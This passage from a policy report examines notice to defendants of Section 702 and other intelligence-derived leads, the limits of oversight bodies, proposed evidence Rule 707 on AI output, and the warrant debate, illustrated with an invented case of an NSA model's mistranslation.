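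Jamshid Muhtorov received the first notice, on 25 October 2013. The FBI had arrested him 21 months earlier at a Chicago airport, when he was on his way to Turkey, and prosecutors accused him of supporting a terrorist group. His trial judge in Colorado thought the government could use the law unconstitutionally, as an "end-run" around the wiretap rules, but had not done so in his case. A jury convicted him, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2021.

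The government notified Mohamed Osman Mohamud of the Section 702 surveillance in November 2013, ten months after a jury had convicted him of trying to set off a car bomb at a Christmas tree lighting in Portland, Oregon. The bomb was a fake supplied by the FBI in a sting. The government admitted that the notice was late. The judge declined to dismiss the case because he could still exclude the evidence and order a new trial if the surveillance proved unlawful. He then reviewed the Section 702 papers without the defence and found the surveillance lawful, though he called whether the government needed a warrant to examine Mohamud's messages "a very close question". Mohamud was sentenced to 30 years, and the appeals court held that he couldn't show how the delay had harmed him.

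Another defendant, Agron Hasbajrami, was already in prison when the government gave him notice (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Late notice harms defendants more than these rulings suggest, because many plead guilty before trial. A defendant who knows that a disputed programme produced the evidence might bargain differently or refuse to plead guilty.

### Eleven defendants, then none

Just Security counts eleven defendants who received Section 702 notices between 2013 and 2018, and its search of court dockets found none in the following five years. ODNI reports that the government gave notice of some kind of FISA surveillance in 12 criminal proceedings from 2023 to 2025, none of which involved Section 702.

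Critics find this implausible, given how often the FBI searches the data in national security investigations. The Intercept (2017) found that 75 terrorism defendants had received some kind of FISA notice since Section 702 became law, but only ten of them had been told about Section 702. It also reported that a defendant named Kurbanov never learned that the government had used the programme against him. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board credited Section 702 with contributing to "well over 100 arrests" for terrorism offences.

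The arrest figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the arrests may have happened in other countries, where American notice rules don't apply. ODNI also reports that from 2023 to 2025 the FBI's criminal division opened no non-national-security investigation of an American because of Section 702 information. If that is right, few ordinary criminal cases would require notice. But ODNI's count of investigations leaves out national security cases, where most of the known notices arose, and tips to other agencies, such as the call to customs about Dana's container.

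The department previously gave no notices for five years because of a definition it kept secret, and it has now apparently gone more than seven years without giving one. The numbers can't prove that prosecutors are withholding notices, but publishing the 2016 guidance would show whether the definition is the reason for the current gap.

### What the judge sees without the defence

If Dana does get a notice and the lawyer asks the judge to exclude the evidence, the Attorney General can swear that an open hearing would harm national security, as Eric Holder did in Kurbanov's case. The judge must then review the surveillance papers in private, and may show them to the defence only if that is necessary to decide accurately whether the surveillance was lawful.

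One trial judge did order disclosure. Adel Daoud was arrested in Chicago in 2012 after trying to bomb a bar with a fake bomb supplied by the FBI. In January 2014 Judge Sharon Coleman ruled that his lawyer, who had a top secret clearance, could read the FISA application, though she acknowledged that no court had ever allowed this. She had asked the government why a cleared lawyer shouldn't see the papers, and its only answer was that it had never been done.

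The appeals court reversed her in June. It held that a security clearance was not enough, because the lawyer must also need to know the information, and the trial judge had not established that. The appeals judges had questioned the government in a closed session, with no warning to the defence. One of them, Ilana Rovner, added an opinion about a problem the ruling left unsolved. Defendants who say the government lied to get a warrant must point to the false statement, which they can't do without reading the application.

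Private review works tolerably well for checking whether a certification existed and whether analysts followed their procedures, but badly for deciding what a message meant or whether officers would have opened the container anyway. If the supplier wrote in Turkish that someone would bring the *parça*, a judge reading "component" in the translation has no reason to suspect it meant a piece of furniture, while Dana would see that at once.

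Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, prosecutors can privately ask the judge during discovery to let them withhold a classified document or replace it with a summary or an agreed statement of facts. Courts usually ask whether the information would be relevant and helpful to the defence, but the judge may have only a rough idea of what the defence will argue. According to Just Security, prosecutors can use these private filings to argue that their evidence did not derive from Section 702. The Justice Department's Inspector General reported that prosecutors had used such filings to keep Stellar Wind, the warrantless surveillance programme that preceded Section 702, out of every criminal case where it played a role.

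The Supreme Court took a different approach to bugged conversations in *Alderman v. United States* (1969). It held that whether evidence came from illegal surveillance is often too complicated a question for a judge to settle alone, so the defence must take part. The government argues that *Alderman* applies only after a court has found the surveillance illegal. That reading would deny defendants the documents they need to show that the surveillance was illegal.

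### Surveillance with no notice statute

No statute requires the government to tell a defendant about surveillance abroad under Executive Order 12333. If the NSA had picked up Dana's email from a cable overseas, Dana's lawyer would have to rely on *Brady* and Rule 16.

The Constitution may also require notice. In the appeal of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, the appeals court for the western states ruled in 2020 that the Fourth Amendment requires notice when prosecutors use information from surveillance of a defendant under the government's "foreign intelligence authorities", according to Reagan. Those words seem broad enough to include the executive order. The ruling didn't change the outcome for Moalin, because the judges decided that any missing notice had not harmed him. It also doesn't bind courts in Ohio. So if the NSA held the same email under both authorities, Dana's right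 to notice could depend on which copy reached the FBI.

### When software chose the suspect

A FISA notice identifies the legal authority for the surveillance. In *United States v. Mohammad*, a terrorism case in Ohio, the notices in December 2015 specified which of electronic surveillance, physical searches and Section 702 acquisitions applied to each defendant. Dana couldn't learn from a notice like that whether a person or a program had found the email.

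Defendants have had more success with police software. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), detectives in West New York, New Jersey, were looking for a man who had robbed a shop. The state's fusion center ran a face search on a still image and found no match. The detectives then sent their footage to the New York City police, whose examiner made a new still and suggested Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses picked him out of photo line-ups, and prosecutors charged him.

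Arteaga's lawyers asked how the search had worked, but the trial judge refused to order disclosure. A New Jersey appeals court reversed that decision, holding that he was entitled to learn which software and databases the police had used, how the software was designed and operated, and other details bearing on its reliability. The appeals judges reasoned that nobody could tell whether the information would help Arteaga until his lawyers had seen it. Under *Brady*, by contrast, prosecutors usually decide first whether something is helpful. The failed first search shows why these details matter, since searching a different database with a different still gave a different answer.

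But Arteaga already knew about the search. Some states have passed laws for defendants who don't know. Washington requires agencies to tell defendants before trial if they used facial recognition on them. Under a Maryland law that took effect in October 2024, prosecutors must also name the system, describe the databases and hand over the results that led police to investigate the defendant further. California's rule instead covers police reports written with AI. Departments must disclose the use of AI in the report and keep the first draft.

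None of these laws was written for a classified system that ranks intercepted messages.

| Where the lead came from | Must anyone tell the defendant? | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An individual FISA order or Section 702 | Yes, if the government uses evidence obtained or derived from it | The government decides what counts as derived |
| Executive Order 12333 | No statute requires it; one appeals court has found a constitutional duty | Most federal courts have no such ruling |
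| Location data bought from a broker | No federal statute requires it | Prosecutors may treat it as background |
| A police face search | In some states, including Maryland and Washington | Elsewhere, the defence has to find out and ask |
| A language model's summary or ranking | No general federal rule requires it | The agent's memo may be exempt from Rule 16 |

### Rule 707 would govern evidence, not tips

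The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence has been studying AI for three years. Its proposed Rule 707 would require anyone who offers a machine's conclusion in court without an expert witness to show that the conclusion is reliable, as is required for an expert's opinion. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), and many commenters objected that the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

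On 7 May 2026, the committee declined to move the rule forward. It produced a new draft for further study, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The draft covers only AI, normally requires an expert to explain how the system works, and requires the party offering the output to give the other side reasonable notice. The committee above it also took no action in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

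The committee then scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

The rule was meant to close a real gap. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. He would bring such statements under the hearsay rule, which generally keeps witnesses from repeating what someone else told them. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum 2026) reproduces his summary.

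Neither proposal would help Dana. Rule 707 applies to output offered at trial, and Dana's prosecutors would offer only the container and the paperwork. The rule also wouldn't apply if an agent had openly relied on a model's summary to get a search warrant, because the federal evidence rules, except those on privilege, don't apply to warrant applications or grand juries. Those rules don't bind judges deciding whether to exclude evidence either. The hearsay approach has a similar limit, because hearsay is a statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. A customs officer who testifies to opening the container "after receiving information" is only explaining why the search took place, and courts often allow that.

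The notice clause in the new draft has the same limit. It requires notice "of the intent to offer the evidence", so an agency that uses the output only as a lead never has to give notice.

### How much secrecy the government needs

The government's main argument is that disclosure would alert the people it is watching. Critics answer that a Section 702 notice is one paragraph of standard wording that never names the target, and that a prosecution already reveals the investigation. Their answer is persuasive for someone like Mohamud, who learned at his arrest that the FBI had been following him, but much less so for Dana. A customs inspection looks routine, and Dana may write to only one person abroad whom American intelligence would plausibly watch. Dana would learn from a notice that the NSA was reading the supplier's mail, and perhaps the supplier would soon learn it too.

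As in the drug cases, though, the government can drop the charge to protect its source, and it has little reason to lose a source on arms trafficking over a few under-declared chairs.

The argument for keeping software secret is stronger for some details than for others. NSA officials have said publicly that they want AI to help sort what the agency collects, so confirming that a program ranked a message would reveal little. But publishing how often the program misses messages in a particular dialect could help a target choose a dialect that the program often misses.

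Letting security-cleared defence lawyers see the papers would meet the objection that disclosure makes them public. Such lawyers already handle classified evidence in terrorism trials, but they can't discuss it freely with the client, who may be the only person able to explain that the *parça* was a chair leg. The judge could approve particular questions for the client, though a specific question can reveal the secret.

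A court could instead appoint an independent cleared lawyer to argue against the government in the closed session. Britain uses such lawyers, called special advocates, in some civil and immigration hearings. The independent lawyer would help with technical questions, such as what "derived from" means or whether a list of 200 ranked messages made a weak match hard to notice, but would know even less of Dana's side of the story than Dana's own lawyer.

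One option, borrowed from *Arteaga*, is to disclose the tool but not the source. Dana's lawyer might then learn that software had ranked the lead, how the agency had tested the software, and how many other people it had flagged, but not where the email came from. General test results wouldn't settle whether the software was right about Dana, and *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* notes that people often can't explain an individual result from a machine-learning model. The lawyer would also need the score, the question the analyst asked and the original message, but disclosing the message would disclose the source.

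All three arrangements begin only after someone has told the judge that there is a secret lead. To make that happen, Just Security proposes that Congress define "derived from" so broadly that a defendant gets notice whenever investigators relied on the defendant's messages collected under Section 702 at any stage before the charge. The department would also have to publish its notice policy and list the cases each year. This would produce many more notices, including some for messages that hardly mattered, but the judge would still decide separately whether to exclude any evidence.

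As a smaller step, Congress could require prosecutors to tell the trial judge privately about any intelligence lead in the case, whatever its legal authority and whether or not software produced it. Secrecy is a weak objection to this, since federal judges already read FISA applications. The harder problem is that prosecutors can only report what agents have told them, and the DEA trained its agents to leave its Special Operations Division out of discussions with prosecutors.

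## Who checks the crossing, and where does each check stop?

Prosecutors can't tell a judge about a tip that agents kept from them. Courts, auditors, a federal board and congressional committees also review parts of the route from an intelligence agency to the police. Most are responsible for one agency or one kind of event, such as a search, but a lead can pass through several agencies in a day.

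### From an NSA report to a county jail

In this invented case, Dana has nothing to do with weapons.

1. A language model at the NSA translates the Istanbul supplier's mail and renders *parça* as "component". An analyst reports that "a U.S. person" in Ohio is expecting components.
2. An FBI agent reads the report, asks the NSA for the name and gets Dana's.
3. The agent has too little to open a case, so he phones the state's fusion center and suggests keeping an eye on Dana's van.
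4. An analyst there texts the number plate to a sheriff's deputy.
5. The deputy stops the van for a broken tail light, and Dana agrees to a search. There are no weapons parts, but the deputy finds Dana's mother's painkillers in an unlabelled bottle and arrests Dana for possessing them.

The NSA has a record of the request for Dana's name. FBI rules limit what the agent may pass on from FISA material, but if he ignored them and shared it by phone, an auditor would find little evidence. The deputy's report covers only what happened from the tail light onward.

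### The FISA Court and the lawyers who inform it

The FISA Court reviews the procedures behind the first two steps. It can refuse the government's requests, as it did with the first drug certification in February 2025. ODNI published that refusal six months later. The court can appoint outside advisers, but it has no investigators. It would have no reason to see a deputy's arrest report, and it learns of violations mainly from notices that Justice Department lawyers write.

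The yearly review is in doubt now that Section 702 has lapsed. If Congress doesn't renew the law, the government will have no new certification to submit to the court in March 2027, but the agencies will still hold messages they already collected.

The lawyers who write the notices work in the National Security Division, which also represents the government in that court. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI sends the division weekly logs of its searches, and the lawyers ask the FBI for anything the logs leave out. The agent in Dana's case read a finished report and never searched the raw data, so Dana wouldn't appear in the logs.

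The division's duty to audit every U.S. person query was due to end by 20 April 2026. Before 2024, it checked those queries during periodic reviews of FBI offices. In 2025, it planned to review queries labelled as not involving Americans every other year at four large offices and every three or four years at the others, but warned that staffing might change this schedule. If the division now treats U.S. person queries the same way, a query could wait years for review.

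### What happened to the FBI's own auditors

The FBI created its Office of Internal Auditing in 2020 on Attorney General William Barr's orders. The office's first audit, of searches from April 2020 to March 2021, found that 82 percent of a sample met the query standard. Its second, covering July 2021 to March 2022, found 96 percent. The office also built a dashboard that let FBI managers see recent searches, although it always had more than a dozen vacant posts.

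In March 2025 the FBI told the office's staff that the office would become a section of the Inspection Division, which handles internal affairs. The office's head resigned in April. The Independent reported that the FBI had closed the office, but in October the Inspector General reported that auditors were still checking every U.S. person query under an acting section chief, and that the Justice Department had not yet approved the move. CAFE, a legal commentary site, argues that without the office's data the congressional intelligence committees find it hard to judge the FBI's conduct.

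The auditors' nine-item checklist includes whether the right person approved the search, whether the search terms matched the approval, and whether the user then sorted or filtered the results. No item covers where the information went afterwards. The office was also auditing compliance with the minimization rules, which do cover sharing, but it could test only what agents had recorded.

### Inspectors general

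Inspectors general can interview an agency's staff and demand its documents. The Justice Department's inspector general has produced the fullest public accounts of the FBI's searches and the DEA's use of parallel construction. It could question the agent who phoned the fusion center, but it has no authority over the NSA, which has its own inspector general. Neither inspector general can investigate an ordinary traffic stop by a county deputy.

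In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department inspector general who led its FISA reviews, has also left that post. The Senate confirmed a group of oversight and workforce nominees in August 2026. *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that several of them will lead agencies the administration has shrunk or otherwise weakened.

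### A watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can look across agencies, so it is better placed than an inspector general to follow a lead from the NSA to the FBI. But its job is to balance counterterrorism with privacy, so a case about smuggled gun parts might fall outside it. It also doesn't supervise sheriffs.

The board also needs at least three members to conduct business, as Travis LeBlanc, one of the members Trump removed in 2025, told Hendrix of Tech Policy Press. LeBlanc and another removed member, Edward Felten, sued, and a district judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while the government appealed. The case was apparently still undecided in November 2026, when James (2026) argued for the board's side in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties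 Watchdog*.

The fired members' prospects look poor. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. Showing that Congress had meant to protect the board would probably no longer help them.

Staff can still publish reports, under rules the board adopted in October 2024. An April 2026 report backed Section 702 (Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026)). Senator Wyden dismissed it as the work of a former Trump appointee, Beth Williams, the board's one remaining member. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, called it a "fount of information" on how the 2024 changes were working. Both can be right, because a board with one member can still gather facts but has nobody else to write an opposing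 opinion. In 2023 the full board split three to two over whether a court should approve searches for Americans, and Williams was one of the two who dissented.

### Congress, Homeland Security and the courts

The House and Senate intelligence and judiciary committees receive reports on Section 702 violations twice a year. Intelligence committee members can read secret court rulings and question officials in closed hearings, but they can't tell the public what they learn. Their strongest leverage was the law's expiry date, because the agencies had to justify the programme to get it renewed. That date has passed without a renewal. The committees wouldn't learn from the regular reports that a tip about Dana had reached a deputy.

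The Department of Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigates complaints and advises on the department's work with fusion centers. In March 2025 the department moved to dismiss nearly all of the office's roughly 150 staff. After civil rights groups sued, the department said it would keep doing the work the law requires of the office, but with far fewer people. Even at full strength, the office would have had little say over Dana's tip, which passed from an FBI agent to a state employee.

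Trial judges see the arrest and can order the government to produce documents, but they are most useful when somebody has told them about the surveillance. Although Agron Hasbajrami received his notice late, a trial judge in New York then examined the FBI's searches and held that some had required a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) covers that ruling. Dana's judge knows only about the tail light and the bottle of pills.

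A sheriff answers to voters and, in some counties, to a civilian review board. Local investigators could ask the deputy for his texts, but they usually can't find out what happened on the federal side. When a federal agency shares information with a state or local government through the Homeland Security Act's sharing procedures, that information stays under federal control, and state public-records laws don't apply to it.

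The table shows what each body could review in Dana's case.

| Body | The NSA report | The FBI's part | The fusion center's part | The arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Court | If lawyers report a violation | If lawyers report a violation | No | No |
| National Security Division | Yes | Yes, where there are records | No | No |
| NSA inspector general | Yes | No | No | No |
| Justice Department inspector general | No | Yes | No | No |
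| PCLOB | If it concerns terrorism | If it concerns terrorism | Only federal involvement | No |
| Intelligence committees | Yes | Yes | Only federal involvement | Not routinely |
| Homeland Security's civil rights office | No | No | Only the department's involvement | No |
| Trial judge | If told | If told | If told | Yes |
| County and state bodies | No | No | Yes, except federal material | Yes |

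Only the trial judge could follow this particular lead from start to finish, and the judge depends on a prosecutor who may know nothing about it.

### The agency that wrote the report controls it

Suppose Dana's lawyer does find out about the FBI agent and asks for the NSA report. The FBI has a copy but can't simply hand it over, because only the NSA may declassify it.

Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, an agency may normally pass another agency's classified material to someone else in government who has the clearance and a need for it. It must get the originating agency's consent first if that agency has marked the material ORCON, short for "originator control". Intelligence passed to investigators often also carries a warning that they may use it only as a lead and must get permission before putting it in a warrant application or court filing.

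The rule has a good purpose. An agency that has recruited a source in Istanbul knows better than a detective which detail would give him away, and foreign services share more when they know their secrets won't be passed on. But the rule also lets an agency that may have made a mistake decide who can examine it. If the translation was wrong, the NSA controls access to both the Turkish original and the English version.

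AI summaries make the rule harder to apply because they can mix several agencies' material and lose its markings. Disclosing one paragraph could require permission from all of those agencies, but an officer who saw no markings might not know to ask.

Outsiders have trouble getting even general records. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) sought the FBI's records of surveillance violations, and in June the bureau said it would begin releasing them on 15 August, with a first batch of 128 pages. Dana could ask for a personal file under the Privacy Act of 1974, but the Act lets agencies exempt many investigative and classified records. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that the Act needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

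### AI rules stop at the same place

The White House's main rules for federal AI are in M-25-21, a memorandum from its budget office. It requires agencies to test high-impact systems before using them and to monitor them afterwards, but it doesn't cover AI used as part of a national security system. Federal law defines that term to include systems whose use involves intelligence activities. The NSA's translation model would therefore be exempt, as would AI built into the FBI's classified databases. The rules also don't cover the fusion center or the sheriff, because neither is a federal agency.

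The memorandum applies to the oversight board itself. In its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), PCLOB promises to comply and reports that it uses no AI covered by the memorandum.

The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for national security systems in October 2024. It banned some uses of AI, ordered agencies to assess the risks of others, and required inventories. The ban most relevant to Dana's case prohibited agencies from distributing intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. The rule did not cover phone calls, and an analyst who checked one fact and changed a sentence could argue that the report was no longer based solely on AI. Still, the first reader might have seen a warning.

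The framework's status has been uncertain since January 2025, when Trump revoked the executive order that led to it and told officials to review everything done under that order. He didn't cancel the framework by name. It isn't safe to assume that agencies still follow it or that they have all stopped.

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Under its recitals, the explanatory text at the front, the Act applies if police start using an intelligence agency's software for law enforcement. The recitals are less clear about cases where the agency keeps the software and gives police only a lead it produced. A lawyer could argue that software which regularly produces tips for ordinary policing is no longer used "exclusively" for national security. An agency would reply that it ran the software for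 national security and merely passed on something it noticed.

Britain's intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026). The group, which campaigns against mass surveillance, says governments have kept exempting the agencies even when regulating AI, and finds serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act, the main surveillance law. Its legal findings are stronger than its account of how the agencies use AI, which relies on limited public information and assumptions based on other countries.

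In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how both the intelligence agencies and the police use covert powers. America has no equivalent. In a British version of Dana's case, the commissioner's inspectors could in principle examine both the agency's part and the police's, although a casual tip might be no easier to find than in America.

### Are intelligence agencies already closely watched?

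Defenders of the current system say that intelligence agencies are among the most closely overseen parts of government, and they have a strong case for Section 702 searches. Few police departments examine their officers' database searches as closely. Besides the lawyer's approval beforehand, two sets of auditors reviewed every recorded search for an American in the year after April 2024. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI ruled on more than 800 possible violations and found negligence in six.

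The DOJ Office of the Inspector General credits this oversight with exposing the FBI's past abuses and prompting the reforms. Some FBI staff are already tired of audits, so adding more audits of the same searches would probably do little good.

The defence is weaker because many of these overseers work inside the executive branch, where a president can remove or shrink several of them at once, as happened in 2025. They also mostly scrutinize searches. An agent who misspells Dana's address in a search may have to explain the mistake to a lawyer and an auditor, but may never have to explain a phone call to a fusion center about an NSA report.

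Defenders can argue that the sharing rules also cover the phone call, and that auditors do find things nobody reported. Their best example is the FBI's filtering tool, whose use the bureau now records and restricts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. But Justice Department lawyers found that tool by watching FBI staff at work, and they have no such role at a fusion center or in a sheriff's office.

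## Should a court have to approve the move from intelligence to police use?

Most of the oversight described so far comes after a search or a tip. American reformers want to require agents to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for an American's messages. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has focused on the later step, when an intelligence agency gives information to the police. It limits what the agency may hand over but doesn't require a judge to approve each transfer.

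### Agron Hasbajrami's emails

Only one American court has required a warrant for these searches. It ruled in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident. Agents arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey, on his way to Pakistan. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to support terrorists and told him they would use FISA evidence. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

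The government did not tell him where the FISA evidence came from until he was already serving his sentence. The FBI had searched its Section 702 data for him, found emails he had exchanged with a foreign target, and used them to show probable cause for individual FISA orders against him. The emails were a lead in this case because the orders based on them produced the evidence that prosecutors planned to use.

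The trial judge let Hasbajrami withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence, reasoning that the government needs no warrant to collect an American's emails with a foreigner it is lawfully targeting. Hasbajrami pleaded guilty again and kept his right to appeal.

In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed about the collection but not about the searches. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court reasoned that police often need fresh approval to search something they already hold lawfully, such as a phone they took during an arrest. The judges also worried that if domestic law enforcement could search a huge store of messages at will, each search would start to resemble a general warrant, the open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment forbids. By searching for a name, an agent could learn a great deal about an American whom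 the law forbids the government to target. So the judges favoured treating each search as a "separate Fourth Amendment event" that must be reasonable in its own right.

The judges did not decide when a search needs a warrant. They thought an FBI search of the bureau's own files might be ordinary police work, but that searching a much larger database another agency had built for foreign intelligence raised harder questions. They sent the case back because they knew too little about what agents had searched.

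### Why the evidence stayed in

Judge LeShann DeArcy Hall released her heavily redacted answer in January 2025. According to the ACLU (2026), which filed a brief supporting Hasbajrami, FBI agents had run dozens of searches for him in 2011. The judge treated the searches that found nothing as harmless. For the rest, she held that the FBI ordinarily needed a warrant, because otherwise it could accumulate Americans' messages and search them whenever it liked.

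The government relied on the foreign intelligence exception, which allows some surveillance without a warrant. A court can apply it if the purpose goes well beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would probably stop the government from collecting urgent information. The judge found that the government met the first condition but not the second, because agents had run the searches over many months and the government had not explained how a warrant would have hindered them. She added that the searches would have been unreasonable even if the exception had applied.

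The judge admitted the evidence anyway. Courts generally don't exclude evidence when officers reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. The agents had followed procedures approved by the FISA Court, years before any judge suggested they needed a warrant. Hasbajrami's conviction therefore stood, even though he had won the constitutional argument. He appealed again, and the Second Circuit heard the case on 28 April 2026 but appears not to have ruled yet.

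This good faith rule could limit the ruling's effect even if he wins. The FISA Court has kept approving procedures that don't require a warrant, so agents can still say that a court allowed what they did. The Congressional Research Service expects that, if the Second Circuit upholds the ruling, trial judges in its territory could exclude evidence from searches that the FISA Court still permits. Whether they would depends partly on how long agents can claim good faith after another judge has ruled against the practice.

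### Why the FISA Court disagrees

The FISA Court assesses the programme as a whole. It considers the rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching Americans' information, then weighs the intrusion on privacy against the government's interest in national security. In April 2023 it declined to follow the Second Circuit's view. The FISA Court's approach treats an unjustified search for Dana as a breach of procedure for Justice Department lawyers to report, whereas under the Second Circuit's approach the search could violate Dana's own constitutional rights.

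Croner (2025), a former NSA lawyer, gives the fullest defence of the FISA Court in *EDNY Opinion in Hasbajrami Undermines FISA 702*, arguing that Judge Hall applied police rules to intelligence work. The phone case she relied on was an ordinary criminal investigation. When the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone location records in *Carpenter*, it did not consider collection involving foreign affairs or national security. Croner also points out that the FBI used the emails to seek FISA orders instead of a criminal wiretap, and that the judge never discussed the rule that a search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

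He is right that the omission weakens her opinion. But he also says the rule prevents indiscriminate rummaging, and FBI staff were under that rule when they searched for 19,000 campaign donors. His point about the FISA orders is also weaker than it looks, since the government used information obtained under them to prosecute Hasbajrami.

### The arguments over a warrant

Supporters of a warrant object that agents need one to get Dana's emails from Dana's email company, but can search for the same emails in the Istanbul supplier's mail with only a written reason and approval from an FBI supervisor or lawyer. A judge, unlike those approvers, does not work for the FBI or have investigations to close. Supporters also cite the filtering tool that let FBI staff avoid internal approval. Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, published by the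 Brennan Center, that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, takes the strongest position. Shortly before Section 702 lapsed, it argued in *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) that Congress should add a warrant requirement or let the law expire. Three bills introduced in the current Congress would require a warrant for access to Americans' information.

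Opponents say a warrant would come too late. ODNI says agencies often search for an American as the first step in assessing a threat, when they may not have probable cause. Kash Patel told senators at his confirmation hearing that a warrant requirement did not fit the need to protect Americans in real time. The FBI also runs many searches to find victims, such as a power company that foreign hackers are trying to break into. Croner doubts the FISA Court could handle the workload. In 2023 the four agencies ran 69,207 searches using Americans' identifiers, while the court's eleven judges, who also have their regular caseloads, issued 352 individual orders requiring probable cause.

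The argument about victims is the easiest to answer because Congress could exempt emergencies and searches that the person agrees to, as the proposal that the House voted on in 2024 did. The workload argument has weakened because the FBI now searches much less. Of its 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, about 2,100 returned anything. If agents needed a warrant only to read what a search had found, the FBI would have had to file at most about 2,100 applications, and fewer if one application covered all of a person's accounts. But 2,100 is still about six times the 352 orders of 2023, and it doesn't include the other three agencies.

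The timing argument is harder to answer, because a warrant rule would certainly prevent some useful searches. Police already face this limit, since a detective can't read a suspect's mail to test a hunch. Most of the disagreement is about whether the limit should still apply once the government lawfully holds a copy of the mail. The Second Circuit thought it might, while the FISA Court thinks lawful collection and good procedures are enough.

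A warrant rule would also depend on the FBI recognising when it applied. The bureau never sought the court orders that a 2018 law required for some of its searches. If courts kept the foreign intelligence exception, as Judge Hall did, agents could also claim urgency.

### From a tied vote to a lapsed law

On 12 April 2024, an amendment by Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, to add a warrant requirement to Section 702 failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. It had the support of 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats, and members of both parties voted against their leaders. A narrower version lost in the Senate by 42 votes to 50, and Congress renewed Section 702 for two years without a warrant requirement.

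The same alliance held up the next renewal. President Trump asked for a simple extension, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Demand for Clean US Spy Law Renewal Splits Top Lawmakers* (2026), while Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had said he wanted a warrant requirement. On 29 April 2026 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The renewal included heavier criminal penalties for abuse and more written statements from the FBI, but no warrant requirement. The Senate rejected the bill.

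Congress then extended the law for 45 days, which Senator Wyden agreed to after the intelligence committee's leaders promised to push for release of the FISA Court's March opinion (Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026)). On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension, and the law lapsed the next day. Sledge reports that Democratic support had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead ODNI temporarily.

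The latest attempt to renew Section 702 relies on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has described a plan to attach the renewal to the bill before the new Congress takes office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, links the timing to November's elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, supports Section 702 but expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

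The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress in November, warning that delay would put lives at risk at home and among troops abroad. More than 25 civil society groups wrote on 12 November to oppose including Section 702 in the defence bill, and asked for a court order before agencies search Americans' messages. They also want Congress to stop agencies buying data that would otherwise require a court's permission. On 18 November negotiators from the two chambers had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, still treated the question as open.

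### Germany tests the handover

Germany separates its intelligence agencies from its police, partly because the Gestapo had been both. The domestic intelligence agency can watch people early and on thin suspicion, but it can't arrest or search anyone. The police can, but they need firmer grounds to act. The Constitutional Court reasoned that sharing information freely between the two would undermine this separation, because the police would benefit from surveillance they could not have carried out themselves.

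The court set out this principle of informational separation on 24 April 2013, in a ruling on a counter-terrorism database shared by police and intelligence agencies. It let the database continue because its main purpose was to show officials which agency to ask about a suspect, and other laws governed what that agency could hand over. But it struck down several parts of the database law and required inspections at least once every two years or so.

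One of the parts the court struck down let officials search the database without a name, using characteristics such as a person's religion or the places they visited, and get back the names and addresses of everyone who matched. The court held that such a search may show only a file number and the agency that holds the file. The official must then ask that agency for the person's details.

On 28 September 2022 the court considered the law under which the domestic intelligence agency passed information to police and prosecutors. It applied a test that it had developed in a 2016 ruling on the federal police, which German lawyers call hypothetical re-collection. The question is whether the constitution would allow the police to collect the information themselves, for their own purpose, by similarly intrusive means. The test has two main forms:

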